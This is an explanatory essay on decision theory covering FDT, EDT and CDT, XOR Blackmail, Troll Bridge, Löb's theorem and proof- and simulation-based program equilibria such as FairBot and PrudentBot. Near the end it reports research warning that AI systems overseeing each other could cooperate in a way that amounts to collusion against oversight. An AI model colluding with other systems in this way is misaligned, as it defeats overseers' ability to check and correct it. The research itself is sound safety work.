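The post's main example is a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a predictor that never errs. An agent who sees the million can infer that she will take one box, so strictly speaking she has nothing left to decide. If she erases that conclusion, along with her observation that the box is full, two possibilities remain. Either she takes one box and receives the million, or she takes both and receives only the thousand.

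The agent replaces a function f with a similar function that returns a different act, and makes the same replacement in every process that subjunctively depends on f. This creates no contradiction, because the new function does return that act. But the post doesn't specify how similar the new function must be, and the agent still has to know which processes to change, which is the information the graph was supposed to provide. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by Soares and Fallenstein, presents both the graph-based approach and one that searches for proofs.

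### XOR Blackmail

A graph can also lead an agent to disregard a correlation. In XOR Blackmail, an agent has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumor is true. He then sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay on receiving the letter, or she has termites and will not pay. The letter includes this explanation. "XOR" is the programming term for "one or the other but not both".

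An agent who follows EDT pays because, given that the letter has come, paying means that she has no termites and loses only $1,000, while refusing means that she has them and loses $1,000,000. But paying does not affect whether she has termites. Suppose that 10 per cent of such rumors are true. An agent who would pay gets the letter only when she has no termites, so she loses $1,000,000 a tenth of the time and $1,000 the rest of the time, or $100,900 on average. An agent who would refuse gets the letter only when she has termites, and loses $100,000 on average.

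In FDT's graph, the termites and the agent's output on the input "letter" each have an arrow to the letter. No arrow runs from her output to the termites. If she sets the output to "pay", she changes the probability that the letter comes, but the chance of termites stays at 10 per cent. Her expected losses are the two just calculated, so she refuses to pay.

CDT also recommends refusing, but it relies on a stranger counterfactual. If asked what would have happened had she paid, a CDT agent would say that she would still have received the letter and had termites, which would mean that an infallible predictor had made a mistake. An FDT agent would say that the letter would not have come.

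Soares and Fallenstein devised an earlier version of this case with larger sums. An AI investor has a 0.4 per cent chance of losing $150 million to a company scandal, and the sender of the letter asks for $100 million. An investor who would pay loses $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for one who would refuse.

Some defenders of EDT respond to cases like the cat parasite by pointing out that an agent can notice her own fondness for cats. Once she has, acting on it gives her no further evidence of infection. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that self-knowledge doesn't help in XOR Blackmail, because an agent who follows EDT pays even if she understands herself perfectly.

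This is a strong objection to applying EDT after opening the letter. But paying and termites are correlated only given that the letter has arrived. An EDT agent who chooses her policy before any letter comes compares the same expected losses, $100,900 for paying and $100,000 for refusing, and refuses. The case therefore supports updateless choice at least as much as it supports intervening on a graph.

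### Two approximations of the same rule

In the examples so far, each agent's twin or predictor has computed the same function as the agent, or one very close to it. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares describe an FDT agent who reasons that her twin will act as she does because the twin runs "a close approximation of" her algorithm. They acknowledge that a full version of FDT needs a notion of similarity between algorithms, which they leave to future work.

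*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, a 2022 forum post, argues that a close approximation is not enough. Real agents can't compute an ideal decision theory exactly. They estimate expected values from random samples, use shortcuts for hard planning problems and stop when their time runs out. Two agents will probably do this in different ways, so they compute different functions. According to the post, their graph looks like this, with every arrow pointing down.

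```
              ideal rule
             /          \
 A's approximation    B's approximation
         |                    |
      A's act              B's act
```

A decides the output of her own approximation. When she intervenes on it, she deletes the arrow leading to it from the ideal rule, so B's approximation doesn't change. Defecting then gains her 1 whatever B does, as in CDT.

For example, suppose A assigns probability 1/2 to the ideal rule recommending cooperation, and each agent independently does what the rule recommends with probability 0.9. Their actions match if both follow the rule, with probability 0.81, or if both depart from it, with probability 0.01, for a total of 0.82.

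| | Chance that B cooperates if A cooperates | Chance that B cooperates if A defects | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A conditions** | 0.82 | 0.18 | 2.46 | 1.54 |
| **A intervenes on her own approximation** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

An agent who conditions on her output cooperates, because her own choice is evidence about the ideal rule, and the ideal rule is evidence about B. An agent who intervenes on her output defects. The post concludes that anyone who wants agents to cooperate with similar but not identical opponents should prefer an updateless theory that conditions.

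Conditioning favours cooperation only when the agents are likely enough to make the same choice. If each agent follows the rule with probability f, their choices match with probability f² + (1 − f)². With these payoffs, that probability must exceed two-thirds, which requires f to be above about 0.79. At f = 0.75, cooperating has an expected payoff of 1.875 and defecting 2.125, so even an agent who conditions defects.

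The correlation also depends on A being unsure what the ideal rule recommends. Suppose she is 95 per cent sure that it recommends cooperating, and each agent still follows it with probability 0.9. If she defects, she concludes that she has probably made an error, which B would not share. Cooperating is now worth about 2.69 and defecting about 2.93. Defecting becomes the better choice once she is more than about 92 per cent sure.

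If A learns for certain what the rule recommends, this knowledge screens off the two acts from each other. Suppose the rule recommends cooperating. B then cooperates with probability 0.9 whatever A does, so A expects 2.7 from cooperating and 3.7 from defecting. If the rule recommends defecting, she expects 0.3 and 1.3. In both cases, conditioning now favours defecting, as intervening does. An agent trying to follow an ideal rule may thus have reason to break it once she learns that it recommends cooperating. The post allows for this by requiring that nothing screens the agents off, but that condition is demanding when both agents are working hard to discover what the ideal rule recommends.

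The post compares FDT's position to that of a causal decision theorist who counts every physically identical body as herself. She would cooperate with a perfect physical copy, but painting one of their rooms a different color would make the copy a different agent and end the cooperation. FDT is less fragile because an algorithm leaves out most physical details, but according to the post, FDT fails in the same way as soon as the algorithms differ.

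### Can FDT still cooperate?

One possible reply is that two agents might happen to use exactly the same approximation. If A gives this a probability of w, then intervening on her node raises the probability that B cooperates by w, and with the payoffs used here she cooperates if w exceeds one-third. According to the post, that threshold is unrealistically high, since there may be infinitely many ways to approximate a theory. But the threshold depends on the payoffs, and with Yudkowsky and Soares's much larger reward for mutual cooperation, a w of just over 0.001 would be enough.

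The agents might also share part of a rule. Perhaps both follow the ideal exactly in simple cases, such as a textbook prisoner's dilemma, and approximate it only in harder ones. The graph could then have a single node for the simple cases, and intervening on it would change both acts. The post objects that each node stands for a whole table of recommendations. If A and B disagree about whether even one case is simple, their tables differ, so they have different nodes.

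This objection seems too strict. The node in FDT's formula stands for the output on one input, so a disagreement about some other case need not matter. But the formula has a similar problem. The node's name includes the agent's probabilities P and her graph G. If we read the formula literally, two agents who run identical code but differ in one irrelevant belief have different nodes, and the modeller has to add an arrow to connect them. FDT therefore needs an account of similarity even for some agents with the same source code.

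A commenter on the post rejects the idea that an agent's software determines which nodes she must use. On this view, people add logical nodes to a model because those nodes help predict what happens when an agent decides, and agents who care about different things may reasonably draw different graphs. A could therefore treat the ideal rule as what she decides. If she sets it to "cooperate", each agent cooperates with probability 0.9 and her expected payoff is 2.8, compared with 1.2 if she sets it to "defect", so she prefers "cooperate".

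The commenter is right that FDT allows this graph, but FDT doesn't require it, and A could do better still by intervening on her own output and leaving the ideal rule alone. The lack of a method for deriving the graph is most serious here, because if the modeller may choose between the two graphs, FDT recommends nothing until she has chosen, and she may well choose the graph that yields the advice she already favored.

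The post considers a related proposal, in which agents reason as if they were the ideal reasoner. Each knows that both approximations lie downstream of the ideal rule, so each asks what that rule should output, and both cooperate. The post gives a reason to doubt that this works. Suppose A imagines that she is the ideal reasoner, playing against an opponent who only imagines being ideal. She expects her opponent to cooperate, believing that both players are ideal, and she sees that defecting would not change this. Her opponent reasons in the same way, so both defect. The post leaves open whether agents like these really affect each other through the graph, and suggests that a proper formalisation might settle the matter.

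Intervening works better when one program derives from the other. If B's approximation is a noisy copy of A's, an arrow runs from A's node to B's, so intervening on A's node affects B's. Similarly, if the predictor in Newcomb's problem models the agent's own approximation, her prediction is downstream of it and FDT recommends taking one box. If she is only a good judge of character, FDT might recommend taking both, according to the post.

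The post also concedes that agents with little computing power may misjudge how correlated they are, and that two AIs that start from different basic principles and gradually improve may never become similar enough to cooperate. It offers no neutral measure on which conditioning does better. It assumes that a reasonable theory should recommend cooperating with a similar opponent, so its argument has little force for anyone content to defect against a near-twin.

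### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge*, another forum post, presents results by Sam Eisenstat, including a case that seems to favor intervening. An agent wants to cross a bridge. She gets 10 if she crosses safely and 0 if she stays where she is. If she crosses for a bad reason, such as a contradiction in her own logic, a troll blows up the bridge and she gets −10.

In the version aimed at EDT, the agent conditions on each act and takes the better one, staying put if they tie. To keep her conditional probabilities defined, she also follows a "chicken rule" of immediately performing any act to which she gives a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if she crosses because of this rule. She is certain of anything she can prove. It seems she should cross, as long as she thinks her logic is probably sound.

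She doesn't, because of Löb's theorem. By this theorem, if a system of arithmetic can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself.

1. Suppose I can prove that crossing gets me −10.
2. Suppose also that I cross. I can't have crossed because it looked better, since I would have expected −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. So I must have crossed because of the chicken rule.
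3. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing does get me −10.
4. So if I can prove that crossing gets me −10, it does.

By Löb's theorem, she can now prove outright that crossing gets her −10, so she doesn't cross. She would still refuse if she would lose only 0.000001 in the explosion, because she is certain that it would happen. Eisenstat's argument also applies to an agent who learns by logical induction and explores at random, if the troll also punishes random crossings. This agent may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, until she finds the proof and stops.

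*Troll Bridge* compares this to the problem in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, which, like the parasite example, has a common cause. Unsound logic would make the agent cross and make the troll destroy the bridge. Because the agent conditions on her act, she treats crossing as evidence that her logic is unsound. An agent who intervened on her act would delete the arrow from her logic to her crossing. If she assigned probability e to her logic being unsound, she would expect 10 − 20e from crossing, and would cross whenever e was below one-half.

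This makes it harder to accept the advice of *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, and the post itself reaches no firm conclusion about the case. The two graphs have the same shape. With the near-twins, the ideal rule is a parent of both A's act and B's. On the bridge, the soundness of the agent's logic is a parent of both her act and the troll's. Conditioning on the act keeps both correlations, so the agent cooperates but doesn't cross. If she intervenes on the act instead, both correlations break, and she crosses but doesn't cooperate. To justify both cooperating and crossing, we need a reason beyond the pattern of arrows to treat the ideal rule as part of what she decides and the soundness of her logic as a fact outside her control.

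A commenter on *Troll Bridge* thinks the agent's reasoning is sane, not mistaken. In the version where she acts only on proofs, she would cross only if she had proved that crossing was safe. That would require proving her own logic consistent, which a consistent system of this kind can't do, so crossing would show that her logic is inconsistent. The post's author replies with an analogy to chess. A player considering a strange move has to work out what it leads to before she calls it insane. If she assumes that only a mad player would make it, and that a mad player would go on to lose, she may reject a good move only because she always rejects it.

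The chess analogy is persuasive about how to evaluate an act, but it doesn't provide the numbers that an intervening agent needs. She has to get her estimate of 10 − 20e from some method of forming logical counterfactuals, and revise it if the evidence contradicts it. An agent whose designer hard-coded the belief that crossing is worth 10 would pass Eisenstat's test, but she would also keep walking onto bridges that actually blow up.

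## Proving what another program will do from its source code

Löb's theorem stops Eisenstat's agent from crossing the bridge, but it can also lead two programs to cooperate if each can read the other's source code before it moves. Game theorists studied this setting long before anyone connected it with Löb's theorem. The first programs they wrote for it only compared their own source code with the other program's.

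### Submitting a program instead of a move

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a game in which each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. A computer gives each program the other's source code, runs both, and treats their outputs as the players' moves. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could get a higher payoff by submitting a different program while the other player's stays the same.

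Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Others had described such programs in the 1980s, and later writers call this one CliqueBot.

```
def clique_bot(opponent):
    return "cooperate" if opponent == my_source else "defect"
```

`my_source` stands for the program's own text, which a program can reproduce by Kleene's recursion theorem, the same theorem that lets an FDT agent's graph refer to itself. If both players submit `clique_bot`, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits a different program instead, `clique_bot` defects against it, so that player gets at most 1. The pair of `clique_bot` programs is therefore a program equilibrium, even though two players who chose their actions directly would each gain by defecting.

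Now suppose one player types an extra space at the end of a line. Each program compares the other's text with its own, finds a difference and defects, so both players get 1. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016), the same thing happens when someone adds a comment or writes the program in another language. A player could give her program a list of acceptable opponents, but then it would cooperate only with programs she had thought of.

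Tennenholtz also proved a much more general result. Suppose the players choose acts independently, possibly at random. Some program equilibrium yields the resulting payoffs as long as each player gets at least what she could secure if all the others tried to minimize her payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a podcast interview, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld gives the example of one player who always cooperates and another who cooperates 60 per cent of the time. With the payoffs used here, the first gets 1.8 on average and the second 3.4. Neither can gain by changing programs, because any change makes the other program defect. Oesterheld has mixed feelings about such theorems because they allow many bad equilibria, including mutual defection, as well as good ones.

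### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replace the comparison of program texts with a search for proofs. Their program FairBot looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates, unless Peano arithmetic proves something false.

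FairBot clearly cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and defects against DefectBot, which always defects. It is much harder to work out what two FairBots do against each other. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, because in the first case each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and in the second there is no such proof to find. Critch put a version of the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists. All of them either guessed wrongly at first or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. Most expected each program to wait for the other until both ran out of proofs to try.

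Löb's theorem gives the answer. Let S be Peano arithmetic or a stronger system, let S ⊢ P mean that S proves the sentence P, and let □P be the sentence of arithmetic that says S proves P. The theorem is:

If S ⊢ (□P → P), then S ⊢ P.

This is the theorem from Troll Bridge, now in symbols. The system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can also prove P. This is surprising because the sentence sounds like a harmless expression of confidence in the system.

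One short proof of Löb's theorem uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose S proves □P → P, and add "P is false" to S as a new axiom. The enlarged system then proves that S does not prove P, and hence that adding "P is false" to S causes no contradiction. It has therefore proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since adding "P is false" to S leads to a contradiction, S proves P.

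Suppose two FairBots are written in different programming languages. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates with the first". Peano arithmetic can prove every line of the following argument from Barasz and colleagues.

1. □A → B, and □B → A. Each program cooperates if it can prove that the other does.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines the two halves of line 1.
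3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof of both sentences contains a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from lines 3 and 2.
5. A and B. This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

So there is a proof that both programs cooperate, and each program finds it and cooperates. The programs don't need to share any source code. They can even search for proofs in different formal systems, provided that both systems include a common core in which the argument works.

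The logic doesn't favor cooperation over defection. As Oesterheld points out on AXRP, "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels. If each program defects when it can prove that the other defects, and cooperates otherwise, the same five-line argument shows that both defect. The designer has to make the program look for a proof of the outcome she wants.

### PrudentBot

FairBot gets only 3 from CooperateBot, when it could get 4 by defecting. To correct this, Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that its opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot cooperates with everyone, including DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. The table gives the payoff to the program named in each row.

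| | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DefectBot** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

For the second test, PrudentBot needs a stronger system than Peano arithmetic. Suppose it is examining FairBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But Peano arithmetic can't prove that FairBot's search for such a proof will fail, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, and Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore runs its second test in PA+1, which is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Once that test succeeds, the rest of the argument is the same as for two FairBots.

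Barasz and colleagues consider programs whose acts depend only on what they can prove about their opponents' behavior. To cooperate with FairBot and also exploit CooperateBot, such a program must check how its opponent treats some third program. A program that checks only how the opponent treats it can't do both, because FairBot and CooperateBot both provably cooperate with it.

Barasz and colleagues justify exploiting CooperateBot by comparing it to a cold virus. A person with a cold can stay at home or go out and infect her friends. The virus could mutate into something that puts her in hospital, but almost certainly won't. One can describe this as a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by spreading it. The argument is convincing for viruses, which don't respond to predictions of what their hosts will do.

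The argument for exploiting CooperateBot, which always cooperates, is less convincing when another player has submitted it. Oesterheld describes a player who chooses at random between CooperateBot, a second program that cooperates only with those who cooperate with CooperateBot, and further programs that apply similar tests. Anyone who exploits CooperateBot loses out when she meets the second program. Barasz and colleagues accept that no program does best against every opponent, because for any program someone can write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with everyone else. They think one is unlikely to meet such opponents by chance, but they have not made this claim precise.

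### Programs that must stop searching

FairBot, as Barasz and colleagues define it, may consider proofs of any length, so no computer could run it. Critch's version considers only proofs of up to k characters and defects if it finds none. When k is very small, there are no useful proofs to find, so two such programs defect against each other.

Critch proves that the programs cooperate once k, the limit on proof length, is large enough. The main obstacle is that the proof of cooperation has to mention k, so raising the limit also makes the proof longer. But the proof's length grows roughly with the number of digits in k, which is much smaller than k itself (10¹⁰⁰ has only 101 digits), so the limit eventually exceeds the length of the proof.

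Critch's theorem is a version of Löb's theorem for statements p(k) about a number k. Suppose the system proves, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. If f grows fast enough, the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. When p(k) is "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy", the theorem implies that FairBot cooperates with its copy for every k above the threshold. Critch extends this result to any two programs that cooperate if they find a proof that the other cooperates, provided that each program's proof limit increases with the length of its opponent's code. The two programs may be written differently and have different limits, as long as both limits are above the threshold.

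Nobody has calculated this threshold for a realistic proof system, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists it as an open problem. Calculating it for a particular system would require first showing that a condition of Critch's theorem holds, then applying a repaired version of the argument for cooperation. As with logical induction, we know what happens eventually but not when. The running time of a program that tries every text up to k characters also grows exponentially with k, so even a modest threshold could make cooperation impractical.

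*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, to rebuild the theory of programs with limited proof search. Some of its theorems about what particular programs do are conditional on unproven assumptions about how long certain proofs are.

### Simulating the opponent

Proofs about a large neural network may be hard or impossible to find, but anyone with a copy can run it. A simple program could run its opponent and copy the opponent's move, but two such programs playing each other would never finish, because each would keep simulating the other. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this by having the program cooperate with a small probability without running its opponent.

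```
def grounded_bot(opponent):
    if random() < 0.05:
        return "cooperate"
    return simulate(opponent, grounded_bot)
```

The second line gives the program a 5 per cent chance of cooperating outright. Otherwise it runs the opponent against `grounded_bot` and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation has a 5 per cent chance of being the last, so the chain ends after 19 simulations on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and every program above it copies that move, so both players cooperate.

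A player who faces `grounded_bot` does best to submit a program that cooperates. Suppose her program ignores its input and cooperates with probability p. Then `grounded_bot` cooperates with probability 0.05 + 0.95p, so she gets an average of 3 if p is 1 and 1.15 if p is 0. More generally, if `grounded_bot` cooperates outright with probability ε instead of 0.05, changing p from 0 to 1 raises the chance that it cooperates by 1 − ε. With these payoffs, cooperating is best if that increase is more than one-third, which means ε must be below two-thirds.

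An EDT agent uses this same threshold for correlated acts, but the acts here need not be correlated. If p is 0.5, her program tosses one coin in the simulation and another in the real game. Then `grounded_bot` cooperates 52.5 per cent of the time, whether or not her program cooperates in the real game. Her program's act carries no information about `grounded_bot`'s act, but she still has a strong reason to submit a program with a higher p, because `grounded_bot` responds to her program's policy.

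The method fails with three players. If each program simulates both others 95 per cent of the time, each simulation starts 1.9 more on average, and the total usually grows without end. A program could instead simulate one randomly chosen opponent, but if it saw that opponent defect, it couldn't tell whether the opponent had defected first or was punishing the third player.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, prevent the simulations from running forever by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program stops simulating at the first number below ε. When it simulates the others, it gives them the list with one or more numbers removed from the front, so all the simulations approach the same stopping point. These programs can achieve nearly all the outcomes covered by Tennenholtz's theorem, as long as each player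 gets strictly more than the others could limit her to.

Without a shared list of random numbers, simulation can't achieve all of Tennenholtz's equilibria. Suppose that Alice's program occasionally defects at random, and that punishing her requires the other two players to act together. Each of them simulates Alice with different random numbers, so one may see her defect when the other sees her cooperate. Her program can then defect some of the time without being punished. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld says the exact limits of simulation are still unknown in some cases. He expects proof-based programs with shared randomness to achieve everything in Tennenholtz's theorem, but nobody has published a proof.

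Duclaux and colleagues consider programs that receive only a probability distribution over the programs their opponent might be, instead of the opponent's code. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, giving programs more information made more cooperation possible in equilibrium and produced more cooperation in a model where programs with higher payoffs become more common. They treat this partly as a warning, because some methods for overseeing AI systems rely on the systems checking one another, and in that setting mutual cooperation would be collusion.

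It is less clear how well this works in practice. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing programs proved so unreliable in a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. A later tournament gave entrants a ready-made way to simulate opponents. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) had language models play such games by writing the programs themselves.

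### Choosing by searching for proofs

FairBot follows a fixed rule and never compares payoffs. An agent could instead use proofs to work out the payoff of each of her options. She would search for proofs of sentences of the form "if my program outputs this act, my payoff is that", then output the act with the highest payoff. Soares and Fallenstein discuss this proof-based approach to logical counterfactuals alongside the graph-based one.

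The approach works well against a twin. The agent can easily prove that the two programs return the same act, so she can prove "if I cooperate, I get 3" and "if I defect, I get 1". She therefore cooperates, and the approach doesn't require a graph. Small differences in the twin's code don't matter as long as she can prove they don't affect its output.

The word "if" is dangerous here because, in ordinary logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. A deterministic agent performs only one act, so any "if" statement about the payoff of another act is true. If the agent defects, then "if I cooperate, I get 0" is true, and so is "if I cooperate, I get a million". A proof of such a statement is called spurious when the statement is true only because the agent doesn't perform the act.

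Such proofs can change what the agent does. In a standard example, the agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. Its program takes the $5 note if it can prove that doing so pays more, and otherwise takes the $10 note. Let S be the sentence "if I take the $5 note, I get $5, and if I take the $10 note, I get $0". The agent can reason as follows.

1. Suppose there is a proof of S. Then my program finds a proof that the five pays more, so I take the five.
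2. I get 5, so the first half of S is true.
3. I don't take the ten, so the second half of S is true as well.
4. So if S is provable, S is true.

By Löb's theorem, S is provable. If her program searches far enough, it finds the proof and she takes the five. She has made no logical mistake and S is true, but its second half is true only because she acted on the proof and didn't take the ten. The same self-fulfilling reasoning that leads two FairBots to cooperate leads her to make a bad choice.

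One remedy is the chicken rule from Troll Bridge, adapted to proofs. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether she can prove that she won't take some note, and if she can, she takes it immediately. S and the rules of the game imply that she doesn't take the ten, because the ten really pays 10. So if she could prove S, she could also prove that she wouldn't take the ten, and the chicken rule would make her take it. Her system would then have proved something false, so a sound system has no proof of S. If her search is limited, the check has to allow slightly longer proofs than the comparison of payoffs does. The rule solves this problem, but it is also what the troll punishes in Troll Bridge.

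An agent can also fail because a useful proof doesn't exist. On AXRP, the host Daniel Filan suggests a more principled alternative to PrudentBot. The program first looks for a proof that if it defects, its opponent will cooperate, and defects if it finds one. Otherwise it looks for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent will too, and cooperates if it finds one. If both searches fail, it defects. This program exploits CooperateBot and cooperates with its own copy. But Oesterheld suspects that incompleteness will cause trouble, and against FairBot it does. To cooperate, FairBot needs a proof in Peano arithmetic that Filan's program cooperates. That proof would have to show that the program's first search fails, and Peano arithmetic can't show that any search for its own proofs fails. So FairBot defects, which means that no sound proof can lead Filan's program to cooperate, and each gets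 1. PrudentBot does better against FairBot because it uses a cruder test, based on how its opponent acts against DefectBot.

### Is this logical correlation?

Critch imagines two FairBots running on separate computers in separate rooms and printing their answers at the same moment. The first program finishes its proof before the second prints anything, so what the second prints has no effect on the first. In purely causal terms, the second program would get a higher payoff by printing "defect". Critch answers that no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates, as long as the proof system is sound, because FairBot cooperates only when it has a proof that its opponent cooperates. The two programs' answers are therefore not independent, although neither causes the other.

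For some reasoners, the acts of two FairBots are clearly logically correlated. Suppose someone has read both programs' code but hasn't thought of using Löb's theorem. She knows that FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so the two programs must act alike, but she may not know whether both cooperate or both defect. For her, r is 1 and s is 0, as with identical twins. Once she completes the five-line proof, she is certain of both acts and the correlation disappears. Two FairBots are thus an example of agents becoming logically correlated by predicting each other, and Dai had said that he didn't see how this could happen.

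FairBot has no such link with CooperateBot, just as `agent_a` had none with a program that always cooperates. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot and cooperates with FairBot, which is roughly what an EDT agent would do, but it reaches these decisions without any beliefs about correlation.

The theory of program equilibrium doesn't depend on logical correlation either. Its players are people or companies who choose programs, and their choices have ordinary causal effects because the other program reads what they submit. A player who follows CDT and knows that her opponent has submitted FairBot will submit FairBot herself, even if she doesn't think her reasoning resembles her opponent's. Against the four opponents in the table above, PrudentBot does at least as well as every other program listed, so a player who expects to meet one of them could choose PrudentBot without knowing anything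 about how the other player thinks.

Critch says that FairBot benefits from cooperating because its opponent has read its code, which happens before FairBot has worked out what to do. A player who chooses the code can therefore cause the benefit, but a program that is already running can't. Oesterheld says that taking the player's point of view makes the question less philosophical. He doesn't think anyone has settled how the player's point of view relates to that of a program being read and simulated. CliqueBot, for example, is part of an equilibrium but isn't a rational agent in any interesting sense, since it only compares two texts.

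*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* makes the stronger claim that two strategies with similar conditions for cooperating will recognize each other and cooperate "even without causal interaction". Players in the game write their strategies in prose, and a language model carries them out. But the model reads both strategies before it acts on either, so each player's text has an ordinary causal influence on what the other player's strategy does.

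Logical correlation also doesn't require access to source code, since `agent_a` and `agent_b` are correlated without reading each other's. FairBot, by contrast, needs to see its opponent's code, and it can be fooled if the code it sees is not the code its opponent runs. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial part of their setting. Their results therefore don't help with Yudkowsky and Dai's disagreement about agents whose code is hidden.

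## How the correlation enters a choice

FairBot can check its opponent's code before it moves. An agent who cannot do this can rely only on her beliefs about how her opponent's choice correlates with her own. Causal decision theorists accept that such correlations exist, but deny that they give anyone a reason to cooperate.

### The dominance argument

Their argument for defecting against a twin has two premises:

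1. My act has no effect on what B does.
2. Whatever B does, I get 1 more by defecting.

They conclude that I should defect. According to *Vaccination-hesitancy and global warming*, people can talk themselves out of climate action in the same way. If others do nothing, one person's costly contribution is too small to matter, and if others do enough, it isn't needed.

To reach this conclusion, the causal theorist also needs the principle of dominance, by which an agent should choose an act if it has a better outcome than the alternative in every possible circumstance. The causal theorist applies this principle only when the agent's act does not affect the circumstances. Without that restriction, a student could reason that she will either pass or fail her exam, that in both cases she would rather have spent the week at the beach, and that she should therefore go to the beach. Her reasoning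 ignores the fact that revising affects whether she passes. According to Premise 1, the twin case meets the restriction.

An agent who follows EDT accepts both premises but thinks the restriction is too weak. She applies dominance only when her act gives no evidence about the circumstances. Between twins, her act is conclusive evidence about them, so the conclusion does not follow.

FDT rejects premise 1 instead. An agent who follows FDT agrees that her physical act has no causal effect on B. But she thinks of herself as choosing the output of her decision function, and B's act depends on that output. (For near-twins the two replies can lead to different choices, because conditioning on an act keeps correlations that intervening on it breaks.)

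Supporters of both replies often point out that twins who cooperate get 3 each, while twins who defect get 1. Lewis's 1981 answer to a similar point about Newcomb's problem also applies to the twins. A cooperator did well because her opponent cooperated, and she would have got 4 by defecting. A defector's opponent defected, so she could not have got more than 1 whatever she did. On this view, the higher payoff shows only that cooperators face more cooperative opponents, not that they choose better.

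Lewis's answer is consistent, but it compares each twin's payoff with what she would have got if the two had acted differently, which is impossible for exact copies. Causal theorists accept this comparison because they judge an act by what it would cause, whether or not the resulting combination of acts is possible. Their opponents think that only the possible combinations matter. Neither side can use the payoffs to persuade the other without first assuming its own way of comparing acts.

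The philosopher Arif Ahmed has a case that is harder for the causal theorist to answer and involves no copies. You must take one of two bets on a proposition that Bob has written on a slip of paper. The proposition is that past events have already determined that you will take Bet 2.

| | The proposition is true | The proposition is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet 1** | win $10 | lose $1 |
| **Bet 2** | win $1 | lose $10 |

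You cannot affect the past, and Bet 1 pays $9 more than Bet 2 whether the proposition is true or false, so dominance seems to favor Bet 1. But if the past determines what people do, everyone who takes Bet 1 loses $1 and everyone who takes Bet 2 wins $1.

A critic replied that CDT has no trouble here, because by taking Bet 2 you make the proposition true. This reply creates a problem for causal theorists, because if taking a bet can make a proposition about the past true, it is hard to see why cooperating cannot make it true that the twin's program cooperates. Some philosophers also doubt that someone who is certain the past has settled her choice faces a real decision.

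### Choosing an act or choosing a policy

An agent who decides to take the correlation into account still has to work out how. In Dai's 2010 problem, two copies of an agent, numbered 1 and 2, each pick the letter A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they pick different letters, and nothing otherwise.

The correlation between the copies gives copy 1 no reason to prefer either letter, whether she expects copy 2 to match her letter or to pick the other one. If her program breaks ties alphabetically, she picks A. Copy 2 runs the same program and also picks A, so they get nothing.

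In Dai's revised theory, each copy sets her number aside and compares whole policies.

| Policy | Copy 1 picks | Copy 2 picks | Each gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | A | A | $0 |
| AB | A | B | $10 |
| BA | B | A | $10 |
| BB | B | B | $0 |

AB and BA are also tied, but this tie is harmless. If both copies break it alphabetically, both choose AB. Copy 1 then looks up her number and picks A, and copy 2 looks up hers and picks B.

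Commenters pointed out that the problem is easy, since the copies could, for example, decide in advance that any copy with an odd number picks A. Dai replied that he wanted to know whether a general method that considers only the correlation between acts would find the answer, rather than just how to solve this one puzzle.

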